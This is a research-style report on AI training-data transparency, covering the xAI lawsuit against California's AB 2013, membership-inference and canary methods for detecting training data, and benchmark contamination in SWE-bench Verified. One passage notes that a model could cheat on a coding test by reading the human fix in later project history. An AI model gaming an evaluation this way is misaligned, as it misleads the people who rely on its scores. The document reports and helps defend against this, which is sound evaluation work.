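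Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, sees one point in xAI's favour, which is that the law applies to systems released before it was passed, when companies had more reason to expect secrecy. But xAI's claim becomes much weaker if California accepts disclosures as general as OpenAI's. Accepting vaguer summaries therefore makes the law easier to defend but less useful to the public.

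xAI also argues that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. The outcome depends largely on which test the courts apply. xAI wants strict scrutiny, under which California would need a compelling reason and a law closely tailored to it. California wants the lenient test that courts use for factual information about products, and argues that the summaries help people compare AI systems. Finally, xAI calls the law too vague. That complaint has some basis, since the law never specifies how detailed a "high-level summary" must be.

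In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013 while xAI's lawsuit against it continued. He applied intermediate scrutiny and criticised xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. A group of AI researchers supported California, arguing that undisclosed data can hide contamination and illegal material, as MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports. They are right about the data, but none of the twelve categories would make a developer reveal either problem. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2026) makes a more direct point against xAI, which is that the company has already published a summary without apparent harm to its business.

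The court heard the case on November 18, 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by November 28, and the law remains in force. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for xAI during the lawsuit, but Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad free speech ruling could endanger other disclosure rules, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

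### Lists of contents as leads

Orr's more basic criticism of both laws is that even a complete list of contents would show what a developer used but not why. Suppose two companies list the same web forum, but one kept only the most popular posts and the other kept only posts in formal English. Their models would learn from different people's writing, but the lists would look the same. Orr also cites research finding that crawlers can favour older, well-linked websites of English-speaking institutions. A list of domains might show this bias, but not the design decision that caused it.

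A list can still help with simpler questions. Popular AI gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok was trained on one of her drawings. A summary might give her a dataset's name and collection period, so she would know where to look. Because OpenAI names Common Crawl, a website's owner can look up which of its pages the archive copied and when. A match would suggest, but not prove, that the material was used in training, since developers discard most of what they collect.

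Fuller lists might also settle a dispute about secrecy. Open Future suspects that the big developers all pretrain on nearly the same public web data. If so, their domain lists would be almost identical and would reveal little of commercial value. OpenAI's list of categories is too vague to test this.

Specific statements are also easier to challenge in court. Defending a copyright case, Meta identified only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training data. The judge said the chance it had used no others "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

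## Proving from outside that a text was used in training

Suppose a publisher suspects that a developer trained a model on its books. The developer's public summary lists no books, and the publisher cannot afford years of litigation. But the publisher has an account, so it can send text to the model and study the output. It may find that the model predicts the text of the books suspiciously well or reproduces it.

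### Perplexity and Min-K%

Membership inference means judging from a model's outputs whether a given item was in its training data. Most methods for language models use token probabilities. An auditor can feed the model a page from a book and record the probability it gave to each token that came next on the page. Training raises these probabilities for the texts it uses, so unusually high ones are a hint that the page was in the training data.

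Perplexity combines the probabilities into one number. For a text of *L* tokens, where *pₜ* is the probability of token *t* given everything before it:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*L*) · Σ log *pₜ*)

If a model assigns four tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the perplexity is 4, as if it had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time. A low perplexity suggests the text was in the training data.

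Min-K% averages the logarithms of only the lowest token probabilities in the text, for instance the lowest 20%. In the example, with K set to 25, only the token with probability 1/8 is used, and the score is about −2.1. A text that was not in the training data usually contains a few words to which the model assigns very low probability, so a score closer to zero suggests that the text was used in training.

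Perplexity and Min-K% both mostly measure how predictable the writing is. A formulaic thriller outside the training data may score better than an experimental poem in it. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) tests both scores on scientific papers with Pythia-6.9B, an open model with known training data. It reports the AUC, the chance that a random paper from the training data scores higher than a random paper from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Perplexity reached 0.53 and Min-K% reached 0.54.

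### Tests with reference models

Stronger tests correct for how predictable a text is by comparing the suspect model with reference models, which are similar models trained without the text. If the suspect model predicts the text much better than the reference models do, the text's style is less likely to be the reason.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on random subsets of a web corpus. To test whether a model had trained on a given text, they compared models that had trained on the text with models that had not. Under typical conditions, where a model sees each text once, the test's AUC stayed below 0.7 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). It rose to about 0.8 when one model went through its data ten times. Of the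 1,000 texts that the test flagged most confidently for another model, 287 were not in that model's training data.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, used a nearly perfect reference model. They repeated the 50-billion-token midtraining of Ai2's OLMo 2 1B with the same data in the same order, but swapped in thousands of new documents. They drew these from pairs of documents with the same source and similar length and difficulty, and included one from each pair at random. The reference was Ai2's released model, which had trained on neither document in any pair.

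After a single exposure, the included document gained more in probability than its partner in 85.4% of the pairs of previously unseen documents. But the gains varied so much that a test with a false positive rate of 1% detected only 3.8% of the included documents. A refined score detected 8.8%. If only one candidate in 500 had been in the training data, more than 99% of the documents flagged by the simpler score would be false positives.

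Some texts are much easier to detect than others. When the researchers set a separate threshold for each source, they caught 52% of the short posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, but only 5.5% of the papers from arXiv, an online archive of research. Repetition also makes a text easier to detect. The detection rate for arXiv papers rose from 6% with one copy to 41% with four and 79% with eight, although the figures for repeated papers come from only about 100 pairs each. A bestseller copied all over the web should therefore be easier to detect than an obscure monograph. After post-training, 89% of the average effect remained.

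A publisher can also pool the evidence from many books. Banaei and colleagues needed 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection, at a false positive rate of 5%. They needed 87 pairs when they used a more realistic reference, the model Ai2 had released from before midtraining.

These numbers depend on good comparison texts. The team also compared sets of 13 arXiv papers that the model had never trained on with unseen Stack Exchange posts. The test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. Most of the added text came from arXiv, and training on it had made the model better at predicting arXiv papers in general. Similarly, a publisher of crime novels could wrongly conclude that a model had trained on its books if the model had trained on many crime novels from other publishers.

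All of these experiments used models far smaller than frontier models, because the researchers needed to know the training data and, in most cases, to train models themselves.

### The missing false positive rate

To convince a judge that a model was trained on its text, a publisher has to show how often its test would give a false positive. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that membership inference on ordinary text cannot establish this rate for a commercial model.

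They imagine that the developer has collected a book, *x*, and flips a coin to decide whether to leave it out. The null hypothesis is that the developer left it out. The false positive rate is the chance that the test still says the book was used:

false positive rate = Pr[*T*(*f*, *x*) is in *S*, given that *f* trained without *x*]

Here *T* is the test's score, such as perplexity, and *S* is the range of scores that the publisher treats as proof. The probability is taken over all the models *f* that training without the book could have produced.

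Measuring this probability directly requires training many models on the developer's corpus without the book. Hayes and colleagues could do that because they owned the corpus and their models were small. A publisher does not know what else is in the corpus or how the developer trained on it, and could not pay for even one training run on that scale. It has only the finished model, and cannot observe how that model would have behaved had it not been trained on the book.

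A publisher cannot reliably estimate the test's false positive rate for a book by trying the test on other texts. Suppose half of all training runs without the book would, by luck, still produce a model that predicts it well. The true false positive rate for that book is then 50%. But if the model being tested predicts every comparison text badly, the publisher will see no false positives and estimate a rate of zero.

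Rezaei and Liu (2022) had earlier raised related doubts with image models in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*. They imagined a trial in which an auditor shows a judge a list of images that a company supposedly trained on. The company responds with new images that closely resemble them, and the auditor's test flags many of those as training images too. The false positive rate on such lookalikes could be up to several thousand times the rate on the full dataset.

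In *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023) described another defence for the developer. For most images in two standard datasets, they could construct a training log that left out the disputed image but led to almost the same model. A developer could use such a log to argue that it could have produced the model without the image. Their method failed for unusual images, and they tried it only on small models.

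### Later texts, neighbouring months and unpublished drafts

Researchers have tried to avoid the problem by choosing comparison texts that the model cannot have trained on. The easiest to find are texts published after the developer stopped collecting data. However, newer texts mention newer people and events, so a model may predict them less accurately even if it trained on neither group. In earlier research that Banaei and colleagues cite, simple classifiers that did not use the model separated older texts from newer ones better than the best membership tests did, so those tests may have been detecting little more than the texts' dates.

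A second approach shrinks the time gap. One team compared arXiv papers from the month before a model's cutoff date with papers from the month after it, and simple classifiers could no longer tell the two groups apart. Zhang and colleagues object that such "debiased" comparison sets help only with texts published just before the cutoff. The developer may also have last copied arXiv a year before the cutoff, in which case the test would examine papers that were not in the training data and ignore the older ones that were. Official cutoff dates are not always reliable either, and OpenAI has acknowledged that some of its training data may be newer than the stated date.

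The third approach uses drafts. A newspaper that kept unpublished versions of an article could check whether the model predicts the published version better. But the published version has usually had more editing, which could also make it easier to predict. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) found that even small differences of this kind matter. It compared two groups of blog posts that the model had never trained on, and the method wrongly identified one group as training data, with *p*-values of 0.002 or less. The paper proposes using artificial comparison texts instead, but a model might also find machine-written text easier or harder to predict than an author's own.

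Comparing a published text with its drafts would be an unreliable test even if the drafts were as polished as the final text, because publishing a text changes the rest of the web. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, with "Leo Osborne" as likely as "Harry Potter". A model trained only on Wikipedia would predict the published book better than a version with Leo Osborne in it, because Wikipedia often mentions Harry Potter. The comparison would wrongly suggest that the model had trained on the novel. For the same reason, a model's ability to summarise a book is weak evidence that it trained on the book.

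### A nine-digit number drawn at random

The publisher can avoid these problems by planting a canary, a random string with no other purpose, before the developer collects the text. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news site that adds a random nine-digit number to each article.

The publisher draws a canary at random from the set of all possible canaries and publishes it. Later it ranks every canary in the set by the probability the model assigns to it in that position. If the published canary is among the top *k*, the publisher concludes that the model trained on it.

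The bound on false positives takes only a few steps. Take any model that did not train on the canary. At most *k* strings can occupy its top *k* places. The publisher's draw was random and had no influence on the model, so the chance that it picked one of those strings is at most *k*/|*X*|, where |*X*| is the number of strings in the set. This is true of every model that training could have produced, so it is also true on average:

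false positive rate ≤ *k*/|*X*|

The publisher does not need to know anything about the rest of the corpus or how the developer trained the model, because the uncertainty now comes from the publisher's own random draw, whose probabilities it knows.

There are a billion nine-digit numbers, counting those that start with zero. If the real one ranks first, the false positive rate is at most one in a billion. If the publisher accepts any rank in the top 10 million, the rate is 1%. Scoring a billion numbers would be expensive, but the publisher can draw 9,999 alternatives at random and compare the real number with them. If the real number ranks above all of them, the false positive rate is at most one in 10,000.

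Several weak results can add up to a strong one. Suppose a publisher puts a separate number in each of 20 books. If none of the numbers is in the training data, each has a 10% chance of ranking in the top tenth, and the chance that eight or more do is about 0.04%.

The guarantee depends on an honest draw. If the publisher looked at the model's output before claiming that the number the model rated most likely was the canary, the result would mean nothing. The publisher could prevent this suspicion by publishing a hash commitment to its list of canaries on the day of the draw. It should also report every test it runs, because a publisher that tests 1,000 books will probably get at least one result with odds of one in 1,000 by luck.

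Canaries can't be used for books already in circulation. Developers may also remove them before training. Zhang and colleagues show a canary hidden in a web page's code, where readers won't see it, but developers usually strip out such code. A number in the visible text is more likely to survive. Even then, a model may learn too little from one exposure to rank the number highly. A positive result shows only that the model trained on some text containing the canary, and that text could have been a pirated copy on another site.

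### Watermarked text

A watermark spreads the random signal through the writing. Software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary of tokens (words and parts of words) into a "green" and a "red" list, then uses green tokens slightly more often when it generates or rewrites a text. Readers should notice nothing, but a model that trains on enough of this text will also use green tokens more often. The publisher counts them in the model's output and calculates how likely that count would be by chance. In one passage that Zhang and colleagues use as an illustration, an ordinary writer would have used about nine green tokens. The watermarked text had 28, which has a less than one in a trillion chance of happening by accident.

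The watermark's key is random, like a canary, so the publisher can calculate the false positive rate without a second model. But the method needs a lot of watermarked text. According to Zhang and colleagues, the signal is detectable when as little as 5% of the training text has the watermark. For a pretraining mix the size of Olmo 3's, that would be almost 300 billion tokens, far more than any publisher owns. Watermarks are more realistic for fine-tuning, where one source can supply a large part of the data. Authors may also object to software changing their words.

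### Long passages reproduced word for word

If a model recites several pages of a novel, the publisher hardly needs a statistical test. Zhang and colleagues explain why with the same kind of reasoning as for canaries. Suppose a short prompt has *U* plausible continuations, all about equally likely, and the publisher tries *P* prompts. The chance that a model produces the right text by luck is then at most about *P*/*U*. With only two plausible choices at each of 50 tokens, there would be about 10¹⁵ continuations, so a thousand prompts would have roughly a one in a trillion chance of producing the right text by luck.

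Researchers commonly require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, to count a passage as extracted from a model. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested shorter matches in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. They gave OLMo 2 32B the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it produced the next ten tokens exactly. It did so for 7.5% of passages it had trained on, and about a quarter as often for comparable passages it had not trained on. Roughly 24% of the apparent ten-token extractions were therefore false positives.

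The prompt also must not supply the text the model is meant to recall. When told to repeat a passage, a chat version of the model did so equally often whether or not the passage had been in its training data.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) examined 14 models and 200 books, and found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984* almost entirely. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues studied four commercial models in August and September 2025. The table gives the largest share of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* that they recovered from each model, counting only long, nearly exact passages.

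| Model | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table can't be used to rank the models by how much they memorised. Harry Potter is also an extreme case. The researchers tried eleven books still in copyright, mostly ones that Llama had memorised well, and most experiments recovered 10% or less of the book. Still, a model that reproduces almost an entire novel must have trained on its text. An auditor can't tell from the output where the developer got that text.

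Less careful measurements can exaggerate memorisation. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that this figure counts any five-word match found in generated text about 100 times as long as the book. The prompts also included detailed summaries of the passages, so a model could rebuild a phrase from words it had just received. In 24 of the 243 book-model pairs, reported coverage was between 20% and 51%, although no single output matched its own passage for more than 20 words in a row.

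Cooper, who also worked on the study of commercial models, accepts that some of the longer passages are genuine. The critique matters for copyright cases because current and prospective plaintiffs had asked about citing the 85–90% figure. Cooper recommends repeating the measurement on books published after the model was trained. Such books are poor controls for a test that relies on a subtle difference in perplexity, but they would quickly show whether a method appears to extract a fifth of a book that the model could not have seen.

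### Ranking a text among known non-members

Niu and colleagues partly answer the objection about false positives. Their method compares each suspect text with texts that were certainly not in the training data, and guarantees a false positive rate if the two groups are "exchangeable". Exchangeable means that if the suspect text had not been used either, nothing about its score would distinguish it from the others.

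The method splits each document into chunks and combines several measures, including perplexity and Min-K%, into a score for each chunk. It then merges these into a document score in a way that lets a few revealing passages count heavily, because a model may remember only parts of a long book. If *n* known non-members get scores of their own, the *p*-value of the suspect text is:

*p* = (1 + the number of non-members that score at least as high) / (*n* + 1)

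With 99 non-members, a suspect text that ranks above all of them has a *p*-value of 0.01. If the text was not in the training data and the groups are exchangeable, it is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it would come first by chance at most 1% of the time. The same argument applies to canaries, but the auditor has to assume exchangeability here, whereas a canary is exchangeable with its alternatives because the publisher drew it at random.

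The framework also has a test for whole collections and a procedure for listing individual texts the developer probably used. The procedure is set so that, on average, no more than 10% of the listed texts should be ones the developer didn't use.

| Material and model | AUC | Training texts caught at a 1% false positive rate | Training texts listed when they make up half the collection |
|---|---|---|---|
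| arXiv papers, pretraining of Pythia-6.9B | 0.76 | 15.6% | under 10% |
| Synthetic web text, fine-tuning of Pythia-2.8B | 0.85 | 15.2% | under a third |
| Medical questions and answers, fine-tuning of Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 | 53.5% | about 75% |

The test for collections did much better. When half of the arXiv papers in a collection came from the training data, it flagged about 75% of collections with 30 papers and all collections with 100. A publisher might therefore get good evidence that a developer used its catalogue but be unable to identify most of the books used. The fine-tuning results are better partly because those models saw the texts two or ten times.

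These experiments had unusually good controls. Pythia's training data came with an official set of held-out papers, and the researchers fine-tuned the other two models themselves. A publisher investigating a closed model has neither advantage. The researchers suggest using texts published after a model's release as non-members, which brings back the problem with dates.

Their study of books has this weakness. It treats 105 books published in or before 2021 as likely training data and 60 books from 2023 as books the models did not train on. A high score could reflect a book's age rather than its use in training, and nobody has confirmed that the models trained on all 105.

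The paper also limits how much error imperfect controls can cause. If the distribution of actual scores is within δ of an exchangeable one, by a standard measure of distance between probability distributions, the false positive rate rises by at most δ. But to measure δ, a publisher would need to know what scores its books would have received if the developer had not used them, which is the information it was missing. Small mismatches can matter in practice. In the paper's medical test, putting more long answers among the controls raised the share of false accusations above the intended 10% in collections where few texts came from the training data.

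A cooperative developer could supply much better controls. Before training, it could divide a publisher's books by coin flip, train on one half and withhold the other. Reviewers and fans would have written about both halves in the same way, so the Harry Potter problem would not arise. The withheld books could serve as controls in a dispute about other books from the same publisher. The publisher would still have to trust the developer's list. If the developer had secretly trained on the "withheld" books, they would score as high as the suspect ones, and the test would show no difference.

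### Why a negative result proves little

None of these tests can show that a developer did not use a text. Cooper and colleagues stress that failing to extract a text is not evidence that it was absent from the training data. Banaei and colleagues' simpler score missed more than 96% of the documents used in training, even with a nearly perfect reference model. Hayes and colleagues correctly identified 713 training texts among the 1,000 they ranked as most likely, but could not realistically extract any of them, since the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts. A negative result therefore cannot prove that a developer respected a publisher's wishes or that test questions did not leak into the training data.

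The publisher's options also depend on what the model's interface returns.

| Test | What the interface must return |
|---|---|
| Verbatim extraction, watermark detection | Generated text |
| Perplexity, Min-K%, ranking a canary | The probability of each token in a text that the auditor supplies |
| Some refinements of Min-K% | Probabilities for all possible next tokens |

Anyone with the hardware to run an open-weight model can calculate the probability it gives to any passage. These probabilities can reveal memorised text that the model would practically never write. For Llama 3.1 70B, Cooper and colleagues compared books from the training data with similar books from outside it. For some books, a 50-token passage counted as memorised even if the model gave it a probability as low as about 10⁻²⁷.

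The closed models were much less informative. Ahmed and colleagues got no token probabilities through the interfaces they used for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. Probabilities for only the words a model generates would not be enough either, since the publisher needs them for the words in its books.

A publisher who can see only the model's text output can still use a canary by giving the model an article up to the hidden number and asking it to continue. With 100 guesses among a billion possibilities, a model that never saw the number has at most a one in 10 million chance of producing it. But the model would have to remember the number exactly, which is much harder than ranking it above most others. A developer could allow the more sensitive tests by letting an auditor submit texts and receive their token probabilities, without handing over its corpus or the model's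 weights.

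## Benchmark contamination: SWE-bench Verified

Developers have good reason to keep benchmarks (published tests) out of their training data, because a model that has seen the answers can score higher than its abilities justify. The best-documented failure to do so involves SWE-bench Verified, which was long the standard test of how well AI models fix software.

Each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified comes from an issue (a bug report or request) in one of 12 open-source Python projects, such as Django, a toolkit for building websites. The model receives the issue and the code as it was before the project's programmers resolved the issue, and writes a fix. A program then runs tests that the model is not shown. Some failed on the old code and must now pass, while others check that the fix has not broken anything else.

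The programmers' own fix, called the gold patch, is public on GitHub, and every later version of the software normally contains it. A developer could therefore delete every copy of SWE-bench from its corpus and still teach its model many of the answers by training on current Django code. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) warned that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks.

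### How OpenAI looked for leaks

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 23, 2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and asked other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures.

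OpenAI began to suspect contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description did not ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task. GPT-5 had the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests, and 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details that model had not been given. Another model rated how much new information each answer contained. OpenAI also checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not given away too much.

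All three models reproduced details of some tasks, but some of the published examples are stronger evidence of contamination than others. GPT-5.2 received part of one sentence from an issue and wrote the exact condition that the gold patch had added to Django. Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's ID and described the bug and the fix, with line numbers. Django's code doesn't link that ID to the change, so Gemini had probably trained on the GitHub discussion or the benchmark.

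Claude Opus 4.5 quoted several lines and a comment from Astropy, an astronomy library, word for word. The gold patch deleted those lines, so they were in the old code, which a model can see during the test anyway. The quotation therefore proves that Claude had trained on Astropy, but not that it had seen the fix.

OpenAI did not publish how many tasks were affected. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had human experts reveal each issue to several models piece by piece and judge what the models could add. Every model showed some recall on more than 65% of the tasks and recalled parts of the actual fix or tests on more than 18%.

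The lower figure is better evidence, because the higher one includes cases in which the model only named the right file or function, which a good programmer can often guess. Research cited in *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) found that models named the right file up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench tasks, but up to 53% of the time for code from outside the benchmark.

### Tests that reject correct fixes

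OpenAI also audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 tasks (59.4%).

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need. For example, the tests for one task in Pylint, a program that checks code for errors, import a function called `get_annotation`. The task description never mentions that name, so a fix that calls the function anything else fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the description omitted. One task describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests cover three. Another 5.1% had other faults.

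These percentages do not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that were hard for its model. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the 82 faulty ones would make up 16.4% of the benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark itself, gives an earlier estimate of 5–10% on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

The faulty tests make the leaks more serious, since a model that has memorized the original fix can reproduce the names that the tests expect. According to R&D World (2026), Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% in June, so it failed about 25 tasks. Even if all of those were among the 82, it passed at least 57 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had judged extremely difficult or impossible. It may have memorized the fixes or inferred the names from the style of the surrounding code. The reviewers may also have been too strict.

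A model can also find an answer during the test by looking up the human fix, if its copy of the project includes later history. Searching the training data would not reveal this cheating. To prevent it, Epoch AI deletes the later history and cuts off the internet.

### Anthropic's reply and the trouble with SWE-Bench Pro

Anthropic continued to report SWE-bench scores and gave its reasons in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), its published report on the model's abilities and safety. Anthropic had a Claude model compare each fix with the gold patch and estimate the probability that the fix came from memory. The Claude model looked for signs such as an identical comment and ignored similarities that any competent solution would share. A second program flagged copied comments.

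Anthropic then removed every task on which any of the compared models had looked suspicious. The usual setting removed 8–15% of the tasks in each of three SWE-bench versions. Mythos Preview's lead over the older Claude Opus 4.6, which was 13.1 points on SWE-bench Verified, shrank by at most 3.5 points. Anthropic concluded that memorisation did not explain the improvement.

This is good evidence of progress from one model to the next, but it doesn't show that the new model's score of 93.9% is a fair measure of its ability. The comparison would not detect a model that had memorised which file to change but wrote its own code. Anthropic also acknowledged that its results were consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder flagged tasks. For a later model, Opus 4.7, Anthropic again announced that the lead held without the flagged tasks. The blog post *Incomparable SWE-bench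 Pro scores* points out that Anthropic published neither the list of those tasks nor the score without them.

Press (2026), a co-author of SWE-bench, rejects the general complaint that public benchmarks are invalid because models have trained on the answers. One of his arguments is that models scored close to 0% at first. This shows that having the answers somewhere in the corpus was not enough for early models to score well, but later models are larger and may remember more.

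OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder leaks in its interrogations. It withdrew the recommendation on July 8, 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, some because their tests accept incomplete fixes. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, posted the day after OpenAI's original recommendation, had already reported tests with this flaw, based on a check of 100 random tasks.

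### Four ways to detect a leak

An auditor can look for leaked tests by questioning the model or by using four other methods that require different access. Rewording or translating the tests can defeat each of these four.

| Method | Access needed | What a positive result can prove | How rewording or translation defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of word sequences | The corpus | The test's text was in the corpus | Changed words break up the sequences, and a translation shares almost none |
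| Newly written twin test | An account with the model | The model does better on the published questions than on similar new ones | Practice on reworded copies may improve both scores, which hides the gap |
| Scores before and after the cutoff date | An account, and reliable dates for the questions and training data | The model does worse on questions it cannot have seen | A "new" question may be an old one, reworded or translated |
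| Order test | The probability of each token in a supplied text | The model trained on the questions in their published order | A rewritten copy leaves little preference for the order of the original text |

The most direct way to find contamination is to check training documents for overlap with the test. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed documents that shared more than 40% of their 20-token sequences with a test. A 100-token question contains 81 such sequences. Changing one token in the middle breaks 20 of them, so three well-spaced changes leave 21, or 26%. If Anthropic measured the 40% against the question, a copy with those three changes would pass the filter.

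Something similar happened with AIME, an American mathematics competition. In one answer, Opus 4.5 made a mistake that left it adding 27,903 and 32,768. The sum is 60,671, but it wrote 237, the correct answer to the problem. Anthropic investigated and found reworded AIME questions, official solutions and model-written answers in the training data, despite its filters.

A twin test checks whether a leak affects a model's score by comparing its results on the original benchmark with its results on similar new questions. GSM1k, for example, is a set of new school maths problems that people wrote to resemble GSM8K. Anthropic used the same idea on CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, after it found most of the questions and answers in its corpus. Staff changed 100 items, for instance by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview and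 two competing models all scored higher on the changed questions, so the leak had probably not helped much. That conclusion holds only if the changed questions were as hard as the originals, which Anthropic could only approximate.

For SWE-bench Verified, Chen and colleagues disguised the code instead of writing new tasks. Their software renamed files and functions, so Django's `QuerySet` could become `LedgerSuite`. It also reordered and rewrote some code without changing its behavior. The scores of four models fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. For three of the models, renaming alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered them by no more than 2 points.

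Part of the drop may come from losing the use of legitimate knowledge, since human programmers who know Django also work faster when its parts have their usual names. To check whether the disguise simply made tasks harder, the researchers tried it on 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.3%) both with and without the disguise. But on SWE-bench Verified, the disguise had reduced this model's successes by about a quarter. The same reduction here would be only four or five tasks, which is small enough that chance could hide it.

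GPT-5.4-mini's results also show the weakness of comparing scores before and after a cutoff. It solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified but only 17.3% of the newer tasks. Leaks may explain some of that gap, but the newer tasks may simply be harder. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) cites evidence in favour of the method from the original SWE-bench paper, which found no link between a task's date and its difficulty. That finding covered only the tasks and models available in 2023.

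New questions are more useful for showing that a model can perform well without leaked answers. Mythos Preview scored 97.6% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which took place after the model's training cutoff, compared with 42.3% for Opus 4.6. Two of the three models that graded the proofs were Anthropic's, but the third, from Google, agreed with the scores.

### Testing for the published order

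The order test works if the questions in a benchmark's file are in an arbitrary order. A model not trained on the file should then not systematically assign that order a higher probability than other orders. A model trained on the file may have learned that question 8 follows question 7, and would then assign the text a higher probability in the published order.

The auditor joins the questions into one long text and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to each token. The auditor then shuffles the questions and repeats the calculation, say 999 times. With *b* as the number of shuffled versions that score at least as high as the published one:

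*p* = (1 + *b*) / (999 + 1)

If the published order beats all 999 random orders, *b* is 0 and *p* = 1/1,000 = 0.001. A model that had not trained on the file would produce this result at most once in 1,000 tests, because the published order would be equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks. If nine random orders do as well or better, *p* is 0.01.

The same reasoning makes canaries reliable. Niu and colleagues need comparison texts that behave like the suspect ones, but here the auditor creates the comparisons by shuffling. The guarantee fails if somebody sorted the file, for example by project or date, since any model might assign a higher probability to a sorted list. Benchmark makers could avoid this by shuffling their questions before publication and recording how they did it.

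A low *p*-value shows that the model trained on the questions in the benchmark's order, but not that this raised its score. The test also misses questions that reached the corpus one at a time. SWE-bench answers can leak through 12 separate software projects, which don't follow the benchmark's order, so a model could have memorized many of the fixes without the test detecting it.

### What an auditor could repeat from a system card

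Besides the 20-token rule, Anthropic describes three precautions in the card for Opus 4.5 (November 2025). It removed exact copies of question-answer pairs from multiple-choice tests, and documents containing the canaries that some benchmark makers add to their files. Staff then searched the remaining data for pieces of the tests. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also removed images whose perceptual hashes matched those of test images.

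An auditor with the final corpus could repeat most of these checks. A search for the canaries should find nothing, and no document should exceed the 40% limit. With Anthropic's list of search phrases, the auditor could also confirm that most of the CharXiv answers are in the corpus. Anthropic left MMMU-Pro out of the card because it had found many of the benchmark's images in its training data, and the auditor could count those too.

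Other statements are harder to check. Anthropic reports "low levels of contamination" for many tests but gives no figure that an auditor could compare with a new count. An auditor would need the unfiltered data to find out what the filters removed. The memorisation estimates for SWE-bench depend on the models' answers and the judgement of a Claude model, so an auditor could not repeat them with the corpus alone.

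According to *Reasons to care about canary strings*, outsiders have found that Opus 4.5 can reproduce a benchmark canary, although Anthropic filtered for canaries. The model may have learned the string from an article about canaries that contained no test questions, and the filter may have missed it because of its format. Someone with access to the corpus could search for the source. Gemini 3 Pro can also reproduce a canary, but a Google employee explained that the company instead filters by the text of the questions, which also catches copies without a canary.

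Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examined 61 public claims by 12 model developers about performance and safety as well as data. Readers could verify only 21% of the claims directly from the information published with them. Common obstacles were ambiguous wording and incomplete descriptions of the method.

### Private tests

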